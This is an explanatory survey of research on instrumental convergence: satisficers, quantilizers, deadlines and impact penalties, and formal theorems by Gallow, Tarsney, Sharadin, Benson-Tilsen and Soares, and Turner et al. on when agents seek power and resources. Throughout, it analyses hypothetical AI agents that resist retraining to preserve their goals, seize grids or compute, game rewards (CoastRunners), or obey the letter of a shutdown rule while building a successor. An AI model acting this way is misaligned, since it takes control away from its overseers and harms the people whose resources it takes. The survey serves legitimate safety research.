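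Armstrong argues that a satisficer may not remain one. A maximiser always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, whereas a satisficer sometimes chooses a worse one, so a maximiser with the same goal will do at least as well on average. If a satisficer has a difficult target and can rewrite its own code, becoming a maximiser may be the easiest way to reach that target. He concludes that, without very well-designed rules against this, we should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

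Armstrong's post links to an example from a reader. Sally needs an expected nine paperclips and goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she is offered nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is only 8.5. She can reach her target only by rewriting herself as a maximiser, because she would then hold out for ten and her expected total would be exactly nine.

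Sally's difficulty comes from judging each offer separately. If she could plan the whole game in advance and stick to the plan, she could refuse the nine without rewriting anything. Armstrong replied that she would then already be behaving like a maximiser. That is true in this game, where only the best strategy is good enough, but she has no need to pick the best when many strategies are good enough.

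Several readers thought Armstrong had defined satisficing badly. His agent caps the expected number of paperclips at nine, so it would accept a minuscule chance of an astronomical number. If the cap applied to the paperclips themselves, so that nine were worth as much as ninety, the agent would reject that gamble and gain nothing from wanting more. Armstrong replied that this second agent is a maximiser with a bounded goal. It therefore has Bostrom's problem, because it can always be a little more certain of having nine.

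His argument shows that a satisficer would often find becoming a maximiser acceptable, but seldom that it would need to become one. An easy target leaves a satisficer with thousands of acceptable plans, and the definition doesn't determine which one it picks. If it takes the first plan that works, its choice depends on the order in which it searches. It may find a harmless plan early, or it may find a plan to build a helper that maximises. Another reader thought the helper was the more likely danger, since it could carry on after its maker was satisfied. The argument doesn't show that satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers, but a "good enough" target can't be relied on for safety until someone specifies how the agent chooses among acceptable plans.

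### Deadlines, penalties and limited tasks

Researchers have proposed several ways to make an agent stop, the simplest of which is a deadline. Grace's guide lists short time horizons and goals that take few resources to achieve among the things that would make long-term investment less attractive. A deadline also prevents endless checking if nothing that happens after it can change the result. Gallow's milk-fetching machine has no deadline, so after the delivery it could keep checking forever that what it delivered was milk. A machine told to deliver the milk within ten minutes would have no reason to continue after that time.

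Even with a deadline, an open-ended goal can call for a great deal of expansion. Take an agent that has 1,000 days to solve as many problems as it can and cares equally about all of them. It starts at one problem a day and needs 100 days each time it doubles its compute. Its best plan is to solve nothing for the first 800 days. By then it can solve 256 problems a day, and it solves 51,200 in the remaining 200 days. Doubling is worthwhile whenever it takes less than half the time left, so even an agent with a one-day deadline would solve more problems by renting or stealing servers if it could do so in an hour. A deadline short enough to prevent this would also prevent most long projects, which are among the things people want capable agents to do.

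Side effects need a different remedy. Soares quotes Russell's explanation that a system that optimises some features of the world will often push the others to extreme values, including ones that people care about. Designers could therefore subtract a penalty from the agent's score for every change it makes beyond its task. With a bounded goal, this works like subtracting points for each check, because extra certainty soon stops being worth the disturbance. An agent with an open-ended goal will still make changes whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. The patient agent in the table gains 810 by doubling its compute first, so it would accept a penalty of 500.

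Deciding what counts as a side effect is harder. Soares listed this among open research problems in 2017, along with getting a system to "not try too hard" and to avoid absurd strategies. He also showed how a capable agent might follow the wording of a restriction but not its intent. If the broom's program requires it to suspend itself when someone presses a button, it could do so after building a second broom to finish filling the cauldron. According to Arbital, patches of this kind can be expected to fail repeatedly, because an agent whose favourite plan is blocked will turn to the most similar plan that nobody thought to block.

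Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed at MIRI, limit how hard an agent searches for the best plan. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, whose goal takes no account of whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would choose the most profitable plan it could find, however strange. A quantilizer starts from a range of ordinary plans, such as those human traders might come up with, ranks them by expected utility, and picks one at random from the top tenth, or some other top fraction.

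Picking at random from the best plans, instead of always taking the top one, limits the danger. Suppose there are 10,000 ordinary plans for getting compute, and one of them involves breaking into a stranger's machines. If that plan scores highest, a maximiser will choose it every time. Picking at random from the best 1,000 plans gives it at most a one in 1,000 chance. In general, picking at random from the top fraction q makes any kind of plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the original range.

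The protection depends on the original range being safe, and it weakens with repetition. An agent with a one in 1,000 chance each day of breaking into someone's machines has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 days. The protection also limits what the agent can achieve. If only one ordinary plan in a million would solve a hard problem, choosing from the top tenth finds that plan once in 100,000 attempts. Choosing only from the top millionth would find it every time but give almost no protection against bad plans.

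Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, would avoid building a single agent with a lasting goal. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each of which does a particular kind of task within limits on time and resources. One service might propose a proof and another might check it, and neither would need a goal beyond its task. People would decide what to do next. Demand for compute could still grow, but whoever ran the services would decide whether to buy more.

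It is less clear that the services would stay separate. A company that wants to save on staff has a reason to connect them and let the combined system choose its own next task, which would make it very like the open-ended agent. Soares adds that a system with a limited task can contain parts with unlimited ones, such as a component that tries to use as little memory as possible. Making the overall task safe may not help if nobody tracks what the system's parts are optimising.

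### Where open-ended goals could come from

All of these remedies assume that designers can choose an agent's goal. In Soares's talk, Mickey writes the broom's scoring function himself, but developers train language models rather than writing their goals in code. A real system could therefore have an open-ended goal because someone gave it one or because training produced one that nobody intended.

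People can easily give an AI a goal that is never finished, such as "keep increasing our sales" rather than "fix this bug." Developers also write specifications that describe how their models should behave. *What goals will AIs have?*, a survey of hypotheses about an imagined future system called Agent-3, lists these specifications first among the possible sources of that system's goals. If that hypothesis is right, whether a system keeps expanding depends partly on how its specification is written. A specification could tell it to finish what the user asked for, use no more than the job needs, and stop, but that would not be enough if training rewarded something else.

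Reward can be open-ended even when the task looks bounded. OpenAI once trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to sail in circles, hitting the same targets again and again, rather than finish the race, which a person would assume was the aim. Its reward did not define any number of points as enough. Many training tasks for language models do have an end, however, and developers can penalise wasted computation, which should favour systems that stop when a job is done.

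The behaviour that developers reward also doesn't fully determine which motivations a system develops. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses "motivation" to mean a pattern inside a system that favours actions expected to lead to a certain result. A system can have many of these without having a coherent long-term goal. One could be as small as favouring code in which every opening bracket has a closing one. An agent made up of such motivations might write excellent software for years without ever developing a preference about how much software there should be. The discounting examples would not apply to it, because it has no single total to increase.

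Others expect harder work to produce more persistent goals. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that accomplishing difficult things takes dogged pursuit. It attributes humanity's large scientific and engineering achievements to people and institutions that don't give up at the first setback, and argues that a mind without some of the same tenacity probably couldn't match them.

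An agent at the break-even discount factor of 0.993 would value a result three years away at less than a thousandth of the same result today, so it would be useless for running a three-year project. Any agent that could be trusted with such a project and wanted as many results as possible would be patient enough to spend 100 days doubling its compute first.

Training on long projects is a weaker argument for open-endedness. Engineers can work on a bridge for ten years, overcome every obstacle, and stop when it opens. A system trained on long projects could learn to do the same. It could also learn to care about results in general, because both goals might have led to the same behaviour throughout training. Soares cites human evolution as a case where the goals that emerged differed from what was selected for. Natural selection favoured only the passing on of genes, but it produced humans,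 who value love, food and fun for their own sake and use birth control.

Language models in ordinary use usually stop when a task looks finished, without trying to remove every remaining doubt. They may stop because continuing serves no goal they have, or because they are not yet good at keeping track of very long tasks. The first explanation would count against Bostrom's picture, while the second would leave open whether it applies to more capable systems. The case for expansion therefore depends on whether people give real systems open-ended, long-term goals, or the systems acquire such goals from training on tasks that were supposed to end.

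## What decision theory predicts when the goal is unknown

The agent in the examples so far has a known goal. Bostrom's thesis covers almost any final goal, including goals that nobody has thought of, so examples alone cannot establish it. Philosophers have therefore treated an agent's final goal as a random draw from all possible goals, assumed that the agent pursues it rationally, and worked out which acts become more likely. If most agents with random goals would get a battery, then having backup power is a convergent instrumental goal in a precise sense.

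Gallow uses a weaker standard than "most". He counts an act as convergent if an agent choosing among n acts has more than a 1/n chance of choosing it. With ten acts available, an 11% chance would be enough. The pursuit claim requires much more, since it is about most capable agents. Even by the weaker standard, Gallow finds no general tendency to seek resources.

### Drawing desires at random

In Gallow's model, a world is a complete way things could turn out, including everything the agent does. The agent's desires are represented by a number for each world, with higher numbers for worlds it likes more. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, calculated from these numbers.

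Gallow models the agent's desires as random by assigning a probability to each possible set of desires, subject to three conditions. First, every world has the same expected value. Second, the agent is as likely to value a world a given amount above the average as the same amount below it. Third, how much the agent likes one world is independent of how much it likes any other. These conditions are meant to suit anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis, because if a superintelligence could want anything, there is no reason to expect some desires more than others.

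His first result is that if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each of them. The proof is short. If acts A and B differ, there must be some group of worlds, X, that is more likely after A than after B. Suppose the agent gives every world in X the value x and every other world the value y. Then

EU(A) − EU(B) = (x − y) × [P(X | A) − P(X | B)]

The part in square brackets is positive, so the agent prefers A when x is greater than y and B when x is less than y. In the outage example, the agent has a 99% chance of having power on any given day without a battery and a 99.95% chance with one. If it values having power at 1 and not having it at 0, the battery raises its expected value by 0.0095 a day, and if those values are reversed, the battery lowers it by the same amount.

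Bostrom claimed only that agents are likely to pursue resources, so this doesn't refute him. His claim depends on how many desires favor each act, and Gallow proves a stronger result about that: a random agent is exactly as likely to prefer A to B as B to A. Every set of desires has an equally likely mirror image, in which the agent dislikes each world as much as it originally liked it, relative to the average. The mirror image reverses the agent's preference between the two acts, so for every agent that would get the battery, there is an equally likely one that would rather not.

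By the same proof, an agent choosing between taking over the grid and leaving it alone is equally likely to do either, which is a high risk of takeover. But real agents have more than two options, and the chance of any one act usually falls as the number of options grows. Gallow compares this to asking someone for a number between one and a billion. People like round numbers, so they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either. He also proves that with n acts available, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance, which is 25% for three acts and about 0.2% for ten.

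### Three biases, none of them towards resources

With three or more acts, one act can be more likely than another to be the best of all, even if the odds between each pair are even. Gallow finds that random agents favour acts that leave less to chance. If an act could lead to many different worlds, the agent will probably like some and dislike others, so the act's expected utility tends to be middling. An act with a certain result is more often very good or very bad. The agent picks the best act, so it picks acts with certain results more often.

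The size of this effect depends on how widely the possible values are spread. If the values of all worlds follow the same bell curve, the spread for an act A is proportional to

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P(world | A)²)

This is 1 for an act with a certain result, 0.71 for one with two equally likely results and 0.5 for one with four. An agent choosing among these three acts is slightly biased toward those with fewer possible results. It has about a 38% chance of choosing the certain one, 33% for the one with two results and 29% for the one with four.

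Worlds in this model include the whole of history, so a battery doesn't necessarily leave less to chance just because it makes the agent's power supply more predictable. Gallow points out that if the agent is new and disruptive, keeping it running may make the future less predictable than letting it stop. An agent that improves its own intelligence may also leave more to chance, because it can't foresee what it will choose afterwards. Even if a world without people were easier to predict, a plan to get rid of them would depend on how they responded.

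The agent is also biased towards keeping its present desires. Suppose it will choose between two prizes, a and b, and can first change its desires so that it will certainly choose a. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever prize it likes better. If it changes them, it gets a, along with whatever it likes or dislikes about having been changed. It therefore compares the better of two random values with a single random value. If all three come from the same distribution, it has a two in three chance of keeping its desires.

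Goal preservation is the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible, but other philosophers dispute it. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that changing or abandoning a goal does not in itself make an agent irrational about means, so rationality doesn't require the agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's agent, however, judges a change by the desires it has beforehand. Even if an agent has a reason to protect its goals, that could be a reason to resist retraining without being a reason to acquire more electricity.

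The remaining bias, towards acts that allow more choices later, sounds closest to a desire for resources. Suppose the agent sees one prize a day for ten days, and each day it can either wait or take that day's prize, which ends the game. Only one of the ten plans takes the first day's prize, so if each prize is equally likely to be the agent's favorite, the agent has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day.

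Gallow shows that this bias exists for two kinds of agent. A resolute agent chooses a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, even if it later prefers something else. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do at each later stage and chooses its first step accordingly. In one of his examples, a sophisticated agent gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning a fact that would make it abandon a good plan, and ends up with 9. A resolute agent sticks to the plan anyway and ends up with 99. In the prize game, the resolute agent tends to wait because more of its plans begin with waiting. The sophisticated agent also tends to wait, because it compares today's prize with the best of all the later ones.

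The bias is towards acts that could lead to more choices, even if they don't guarantee those choices, bring more resources or help the agent survive. In another example, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again, for at most ten rounds. It therefore has eleven plans, one for stopping before each round and one for never stopping, and ten of them begin by playing. A resolute agent that is equally likely to choose any plan has a 10 in 11 chance of pulling the trigger at least once, although playing all ten rounds would leave it only a 16% chance of survival.

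More control over people would not necessarily give the agent more choices. Gallow notes that other decision-makers tend to force choices on an agent, so it might face fewer in a future without them. Getting resources does sometimes keep more options open, and in those cases agents with random goals will favour it. But he claims that rationality alone does not make this the general rule.

### Acts that improve the agent's position

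A reader of an earlier draft objected that instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position to pursue a goal later, but none of the acts Gallow analysed resembled improving technology or gathering resources. The reader suggested a more realistic model, in which an agent has a million steps to change a world described by a thousand numbers. The agent can make small edits directly, or first acquire technology and resources that allow larger ones. The reader expected most agents with random goals to acquire technology and resources early and use them later.

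Gallow answered that he was trying to prove things about every decision, not about one particular model. For a resolute agent, a long series of choices reduces to a single choice among complete plans, so his result about even odds still applies. A sophisticated agent chooses separately at each step, which is why he had analysed separate choices first. He accepted that more plans begin by gaining power, which makes them more likely as a group, but such plans also tend to leave more to chance, which makes them less likely. He wrote that he had "no idea which of these biases will win out" in the reader's model.

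The reader replied that even odds between two complete plans don't settle the question, because we need to predict the agent's first act. If nine out of ten equally likely plans begin by getting a battery, the agent has a 90% chance of getting one first, even though any two plans have even odds.

That is correct, but Gallow's bias towards more choices already covers cases where one first act leads to more plans. The reader's model was supposed to show more than this, because the agent can have the same number of options with or without better technology. Whether the agent then favours better technology depends on Gallow's condition that the agent's liking one world is no evidence about whether it likes another.

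For example, suppose an agent has two moves to adjust a dial set to 0. On its first move, it can turn the dial one step left, turn it one step right, or upgrade the motor. On its second, it can turn the dial left, turn it right, or leave it alone, and an upgraded motor turns it six steps instead of one. Three of the nine possible plans begin with the upgrade. If the agent's liking for each plan's result is independent of its liking for the others, as Gallow assumes, it has exactly a one in three chance of upgrading, because a result six steps away is no more likely to please it than a result one step away.

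Now suppose the agent wants the dial as close as possible to a target, which is equally likely to be any whole number from −10 to 10. Without the upgrade, the agent can reach any whole number from −2 to 2. With it, the agent can reach −6, 0 or 6. The upgrade gets the agent closer to 12 of the 21 possible targets and leaves it further from 6, with ties for the other 3. The agent therefore has at least a 57% chance of choosing the upgrade, which gives it no more options than before but lets it reach positions that are further apart.

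Goals that people can describe are usually of this second sort. An agent that likes solving 1,000 problems will also like solving 1,001, so knowing how much it likes one world tells us a lot about how much it likes others. Independence is therefore a poor description of such goals. Gallow replied that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of, trying to be charitable to Bostrom, and that critics should say which one they would use instead. To do so, they have to say which worlds an agent will treat as similar, which means assuming something about what it wants. In the dial example, the result depends mostly on assuming that the agent cares only about the dial's position.

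For real AI systems, the relevant distribution over goals is the one that training produces. Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on what goals future systems are likely to have. Even if independence is the wrong assumption, that doesn't show that training produces goals that favor acquiring resources.

### Power as a wider range of outcomes

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to defend what he sees as the truth in instrumental convergence. He assumes less than Gallow about how likely different goals are. He assumes that a random agent is equally likely to have a given set of values and the same set with two outcomes swapped, that no range of values is impossible, and that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. He doesn't require the agent's liking for one outcome to be independent of its liking for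 another.

Tarsney's agent moves through a decision tree, a diagram of its possible choices and the chance events that may follow them. Each path ends in one of a fixed list of outcomes. A strategy for the whole tree produces a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. At each point in the tree, the agent therefore has a set of lotteries to choose from, and he defines greater power as having a wider range of them.

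Two positions can offer the same outcome in Tarsney's framework, but not in Gallow's. For example, Tarsney can count solving a problem with a battery installed as the same outcome as solving it without one. Gallow treats these as different worlds, and the agent might strongly prefer either. Much of their disagreement comes from this difference. Tarsney's framework fits an agent that cares only about how many problems it solves, while Gallow's is a better fit for an agent whose random desires extend to its own conduct.

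Tarsney considers four definitions of "a wider range" and three strengths of convergence. Convergence is weak if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, strict if it is more likely to choose the more powerful one, and absolute if it chooses the more powerful one with probability 1. The result must hold for every distribution of goals that meets his conditions.

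| Definition | What the more powerful position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other position offers, and more | Strict, not absolute |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other offers, with room to change it slightly in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after some outcomes swap labels | Weak only |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after some outcomes swap labels | Strict, not absolute |

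Suppose the three possible outcomes are a proof, a new molecule and a repaired program. One position guarantees the proof, and another lets the agent choose between the proof and the molecule. The second position is more powerful because it offers the first position's only outcome plus another. If no agent likes the proof and the molecule equally, half of all random agents prefer the molecule and will choose the second position. The other half prefer the proof, which they can get from either position, so they choose between the positions at random. In total, 75% of agents end up in the more powerful position.

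Interiority gives every agent something to gain. Imagine that each of three outcomes is equally likely, and that a new position would let the agent move up to 10 percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. The agent could then make its favorite outcome more likely, whichever one that is. If it values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, its expected utility would rise from 0.5 to 0.6, and it would accept up to a one in six chance of ending up with its worst outcome to reach the new position. So under interiority, an agent will not only prefer this kind of power but also take some risk to gain it.

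The definitions that allow outcomes to swap labels are meant to measure power without regard to which outcomes it affects. Permuted inclusion is too loose, as an example from Tarsney shows. Position A gives a 1/2 chance of the first outcome, 1/3 of the second and 1/6 of the third. Position B offers a choice between two lotteries, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Once the first two outcomes swap labels, B offers A's lottery and one more. But agents who prefer the first outcome to the second choose A, and agents with the opposite preference choose B. The extra lottery doesn't change which position any agent chooses, because its higher chance of the second outcome appeals only to agents who would choose B without it.

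Permuted interiority avoids this because it leaves room to raise the probability of any outcome. If one position is 80% likely to produce the molecule and lets the agent adjust every probability by a few points, and another is 80% likely to produce the proof and allows no adjustment, the first is more powerful by this definition. An agent that cares only about the proof would still choose the second. But agents that are nearly indifferent between the two positions will favour the first, which makes it the more likely choice overall.

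### Why resources fit only roughly

According to Tarsney, money, energy and compute could give an agent power in the sense of interiority, because they help with whatever it is trying to do. If so, every random agent would want them. He concedes that treating resources this way takes "quite a bit of idealization", because interiority requires an improvement in every direction and acquiring resources almost always means giving something up. For example, the problem-solving agent gives up two days of work to arrange its battery, and a person who gets very rich may lose the chance of a quiet life.

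The interiority definition of power also applies only if every outcome always keeps some chance of happening. A lottery that gives some outcome no chance lies on the edge of the range of possible lotteries, and an agent can't change it in every direction because a probability can't fall below zero. If an agent can already guarantee some outcome, even just that a problem stays unsolved because it does nothing, then no other position counts as more powerful under this definition.

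The arguments for survival and information need fewer idealised assumptions. An agent that is destroyed can no longer affect anything, while one that survives could in principle get the same result by doing nothing, so surviving gives it at least the same options. The same reasoning applies to free information, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Both arguments support self-maintenance better than expansion. For example, the argument for survival supports getting a battery if that takes nothing away from the agent's other goals, but it doesn't support owning a power station.

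Tarsney accepts that real choices will rarely if ever satisfy inclusion or interiority exactly. He compares his results to theorems about infinitely repeated games, which economists find useful even though no game lasts forever. The comparison is fair when the drawbacks of acquiring a resource are very small. For the grid, the drawbacks include a risk of permanent shutdown, so an approximation that ignores them omits the deciding factor.

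### No single scale of power

These four definitions leave most pairs of positions unranked. A number for the power of every position would be more useful, because an observer could then predict that random agents will choose the position with the higher number. Tarsney proves, using only three outcomes, that no such measure exists without further assumptions about the agents' goals.

Suppose there are three possible outcomes and the agent can choose between two positions. In the first, it can remove any one outcome, leaving a 1/2 chance of each of the others. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving a 1/5 chance of each of the others. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the other two should choose the first position and remove the one it dislikes, while an agent that likes only one outcome should choose the second and make that outcome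 more likely.

| Agent's values | Expected utility of removing | Expected utility of boosting |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 0, two worth 1 | 1 | 4/5 |
| One outcome worth 1, two worth 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

Tarsney's conditions allow nearly all random agents to be like the one in the top row, or nearly all to be like the one in the bottom row. In one case almost every agent chooses to remove, and in the other almost every agent chooses to boost. A ranking that puts either position first will be wrong about one of these populations. A ranking that ranks the positions equally predicts even odds, so it is wrong about both.

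One natural measure of power, which Tarsney mentions, is the highest probability the agent can give to a set of outcomes, averaged over every possible set. By this measure the removing position scores 0.69 and the boosting position 0.65. The measure would correctly predict what easily pleased agents do, but agents that like only one outcome would choose the boosting position, despite its lower score.

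The problem disappears if more is known about the agents. If an agent's values are scaled so that its best outcome is worth 1, its worst 0 and the remaining one m, removing is worth (1 + m)/2 and boosting (3 + m)/5, so removing is better whenever m is above 1/3. If the value of each outcome is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, m is above 1/3 two-thirds of the time, so two-thirds of agents choose to remove. The prediction depends on this assumption about values as much as on the meaning of power.

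The problem-solving agent can face a similar choice between a battery and more processors. A battery mainly keeps the work from stopping, while processors may make a rare success more likely, such as a proof that needs an enormous search. An agent that would be satisfied with most results has more reason to want the battery, and one that cares only about the rare success has more reason to want the processors. Knowing which option gives the agent more resources is therefore not enough to predict which it will seek.

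### When absolute power is within reach

Tarsney thinks the incompleteness matters much less for an agent that might gain absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be worth more to an agent, whatever it wants. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries changes expected utility only slightly.

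How much an agent would risk for absolute power still depends on its alternatives. In the three-outcome example, the agent that likes only one outcome can get an expected utility of 3/5 by boosting that outcome. It would give that up for any chance of absolute power above 60%, even if failure left it with nothing. The agent that dislikes only one outcome can already get an expected utility of 1 by removing that outcome, so it has nothing to gain from absolute power. Tarsney likewise makes exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good and for those that would lose a great deal by seeking power.

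He thinks convergence may predict little in a world with many strong actors. Today even the most powerful people can't get close to absolute power, and seeking it is risky and closes off other things they value. An AI agent that shares the world with governments, companies and other agents would be in a similar position. Even if it controlled one city's electricity, it would be far from controlling every outcome. Bostrom similarly limits his argument for unlimited acquisition to an agent without serious rivals.

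Absolute power therefore matters most for a superintelligence that could overpower everyone else, and the even odds in Gallow's model are little reassurance in that case. Tarsney says a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. He would rather know how likely such an agent is to seek power when it might fail and failure would be very bad for it, but his theorems don't establish that probability.

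An agent might also have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. Tarsney accepts that this would rule out absolute convergence, because a strong enough dislike can outweigh any benefit. He doubts that it would rule out the weaker kinds, since an agent with unknown goals is as likely to be attracted to seeking power as to be averse to it. But this holds only while the goals are unknown, and developers can try to train an aversion into a system. Tarsney leaves open whether they will succeed.

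### What counts as promoting a goal

Gallow and Tarsney both compare acts by expected utility. Bostrom argues more loosely that acquiring resources helps an agent achieve its goals, without always saying what the alternative is. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that this omission makes the argument seem alarming. If an agent has reason to do whatever promotes its goals, the argument needs a definition of promoting a goal.

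The obvious definition, that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, needs a baseline for comparison. One candidate is the probability of success just before the act. Sharadin imagines an academic who is 88% likely to publish regularly, 10% likely to publish occasionally, and 2% likely not to publish at all. The chances of tenure in these cases are 95%, 75% and 0.1% respectively, so the overall chance is about 91%. By this standard, publishing occasionally would count as harming the academic's chances because it lowers them to 75%, although it is far better than publishing nothing. Comparing an act with doing nothing, or with whatever the agent would otherwise do, has similar problems.

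Sharadin proposes that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some other act. Publishing now and then promotes getting tenure compared with publishing nothing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Bostrom's claim about resources then becomes two claims. Acquiring extreme resources would promote almost any goal compared with acquiring none, but that reason to acquire them is dangerous only if those are the agent's only options. A reason to acquire extreme resources instead of moderate ones would be dangerous in many more situations, but not every goal provides one, since someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now needs only one dollar.

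Sharadin compares the harmless version to a man named Brett, who has reason to eat people rather than poison for almost any goal he might have. Nobody needs to fear Brett unless people and poison are the only things he can eat. Sharadin adds that making moderate resources easy to get, for instance through a basic income that also covered AI agents, could keep the harmless version harmless. The battery served much the same purpose in the outage example.

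Some philosophers instead define promotion as making the world match the goal more closely. If the goal is to count every grain of sand on a beach, counting one more grain brings the world closer to it. Sharadin argues that acquiring resources doesn't bring the world closer to the goal unless resources are part of it. His argument is persuasive only if the comparison leaves out what the agent later does with the resources. He agrees that resources could make a complete count more likely, but replies that this again raises the question of what acquiring them is being compared with.

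The gum example is less decisive than it looks. An agent that cares only about buying gum could use a million dollars to make sure the shop stays open, which is Bostrom's point about remaining doubt. The plan fails because getting the money takes time and the goal is to buy the gum right now. Sharadin also asks only whether agents have a reason to acquire extreme resources, not how strong that reason is, though he thinks it would probably be very weak.

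For open-ended goals, he grants that having extreme resources may well be more useful than having moderate ones. But pursuing them is usually harder and can fail in worse ways, so the attempt may still be a mistake. He also sees no reason to think that most possible goals are open-ended. That is a good reply to a claim about almost every goal, but it is less relevant to an agent that people have told to solve as many problems as possible. Such an agent often has a reason to acquire more processors, though not necessarily to seize them rather than rent them.

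## Theorems about resources and options in model worlds

Neither Gallow nor Tarsney includes electricity or money in his model, so each has to argue separately about whether acquiring them counts as gaining power. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) include resources in their model. They wanted to express Omohundro's drives mathematically, and they argue that under very general assumptions rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources".

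The model divides the universe into regions, which for the problem-solving agent might be a server room, a solar farm and a city. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there, and an action can use up resources, leave them as they were or produce more. Resources include technology, which makes new actions possible. The agent scores each plan by adding up the values it gives to the regions' final states, and it follows the plan with the highest total.

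An agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score. Whether it leaves such a region alone depends on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch. This is a plan for one region that may borrow resources but always returns them, and that yields something new along the way. Their example is building solar panels, which takes energy at first and later returns it.

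If the city offers a "cheap lunch" that needs only resources the agent's best plan leaves spare, at least one best plan takes resources from the city. This result is modest because an agent with no use for the extra resources does equally well without them. But every best plan takes the city's resources if they would let the agent score higher elsewhere than it could with any plan that does without them.

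Caring about the city a little doesn't change this. The agent still takes the resources if

score elsewhere with them > best score elsewhere without them + Δ

where Δ is the difference between the agent's scores for the best and worst states of the city. Suppose it could solve 1,000 problems without the city's electricity and 1,200 with it. If Δ is worth 150 problems, the agent takes the electricity whatever that does to the city. If Δ is worth 500, the theorem no longer settles the matter. The proofs are short, since extra resources can't hurt an agent that is free to leave them unused, and the authors admit that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

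A toy world in which each region is a row of bits illustrates the results. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently ruins it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It scores points for 1s and may give some regions more weight than others. Suppose people live in a region whose bits are 1010 and care about this pattern. If the agent gives their region no weight and has enough 0s to flip elsewhere, it burns at least three of their four bits. If it gives their region weight, it leaves at most one 0 there. The pattern disappears in both cases because the agent doesn't value the region in the way its inhabitants do. This is inevitable in the toy world because the agent scores points only for 1s. The general theorems also allow an agent that gives a high score to a region staying exactly as people left it, and a large enough Δ of this kind would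 protect them.

### What the resource model leaves out

Only the final state counts in this model, so a plan that takes a thousand extra steps is as good as a quick one with the same result. The two days that made the second backup not worth buying would not matter to this agent, and the model cannot represent a machine that is in a hurry, like Gallow's milk-fetcher.

The agent also faces no risk. Each action has one definite result, which the agent knows in advance. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare this to near-omniscience. The calculation therefore leaves out possibilities such as a 0.05% chance that the operators notice and shut the agent down. The model includes other people only as part of how a region responds, and the agent predicts their responses perfectly.

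The theorems depend most on the definition of a cheap lunch, a plan that returns all the resources it uses. They therefore apply only after someone has established that taking the resources returns everything used to take them. That might be true of an abandoned, unguarded solar farm, but whether it is true of a city's grid is disputed.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it plausible that an agent with no preferences about people would gain by taking the Earth's resources. The physicist Frank Tipler had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that abundance elsewhere gives such an agent no reason to leave anything behind. They note that each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds around 100 million more in living matter. The agent would leave that energy alone only if collecting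 it used more resources than it yielded. This is a good answer to Tipler, but it applies to an agent so powerful that people cannot make the energy too hard to collect. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that weaker agents may gain more from trade than from force.

Tarsney warns in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that results that depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment can give only limited support to instrumental convergence. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume very little about what the agent wants, but a great deal about its environment. Their theorems are good evidence that an agent would expand into whatever it can take without lasting loss, but they don't establish how much it would have to give up to take anything else.

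### Power as the average ability to achieve goals

The best-known theorems concern options rather than resources. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. The model has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that taking a given action in one state leads to another. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent receives at every step it spends in that state. Later rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes the expected total of these discounted rewards.

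They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it as follows:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward an agent can expect to collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent is already there and can't affect that reward. The average is over many possible reward functions. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

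Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can choose between two states to stay in, it picks the better one, and its POWER is 2/3. With three states it is 3/4, and with n it is n/(n + 1). The gains shrink quickly. An agent that can choose among ten states already has a POWER of about 0.91, so more options could add at most about 0.09.

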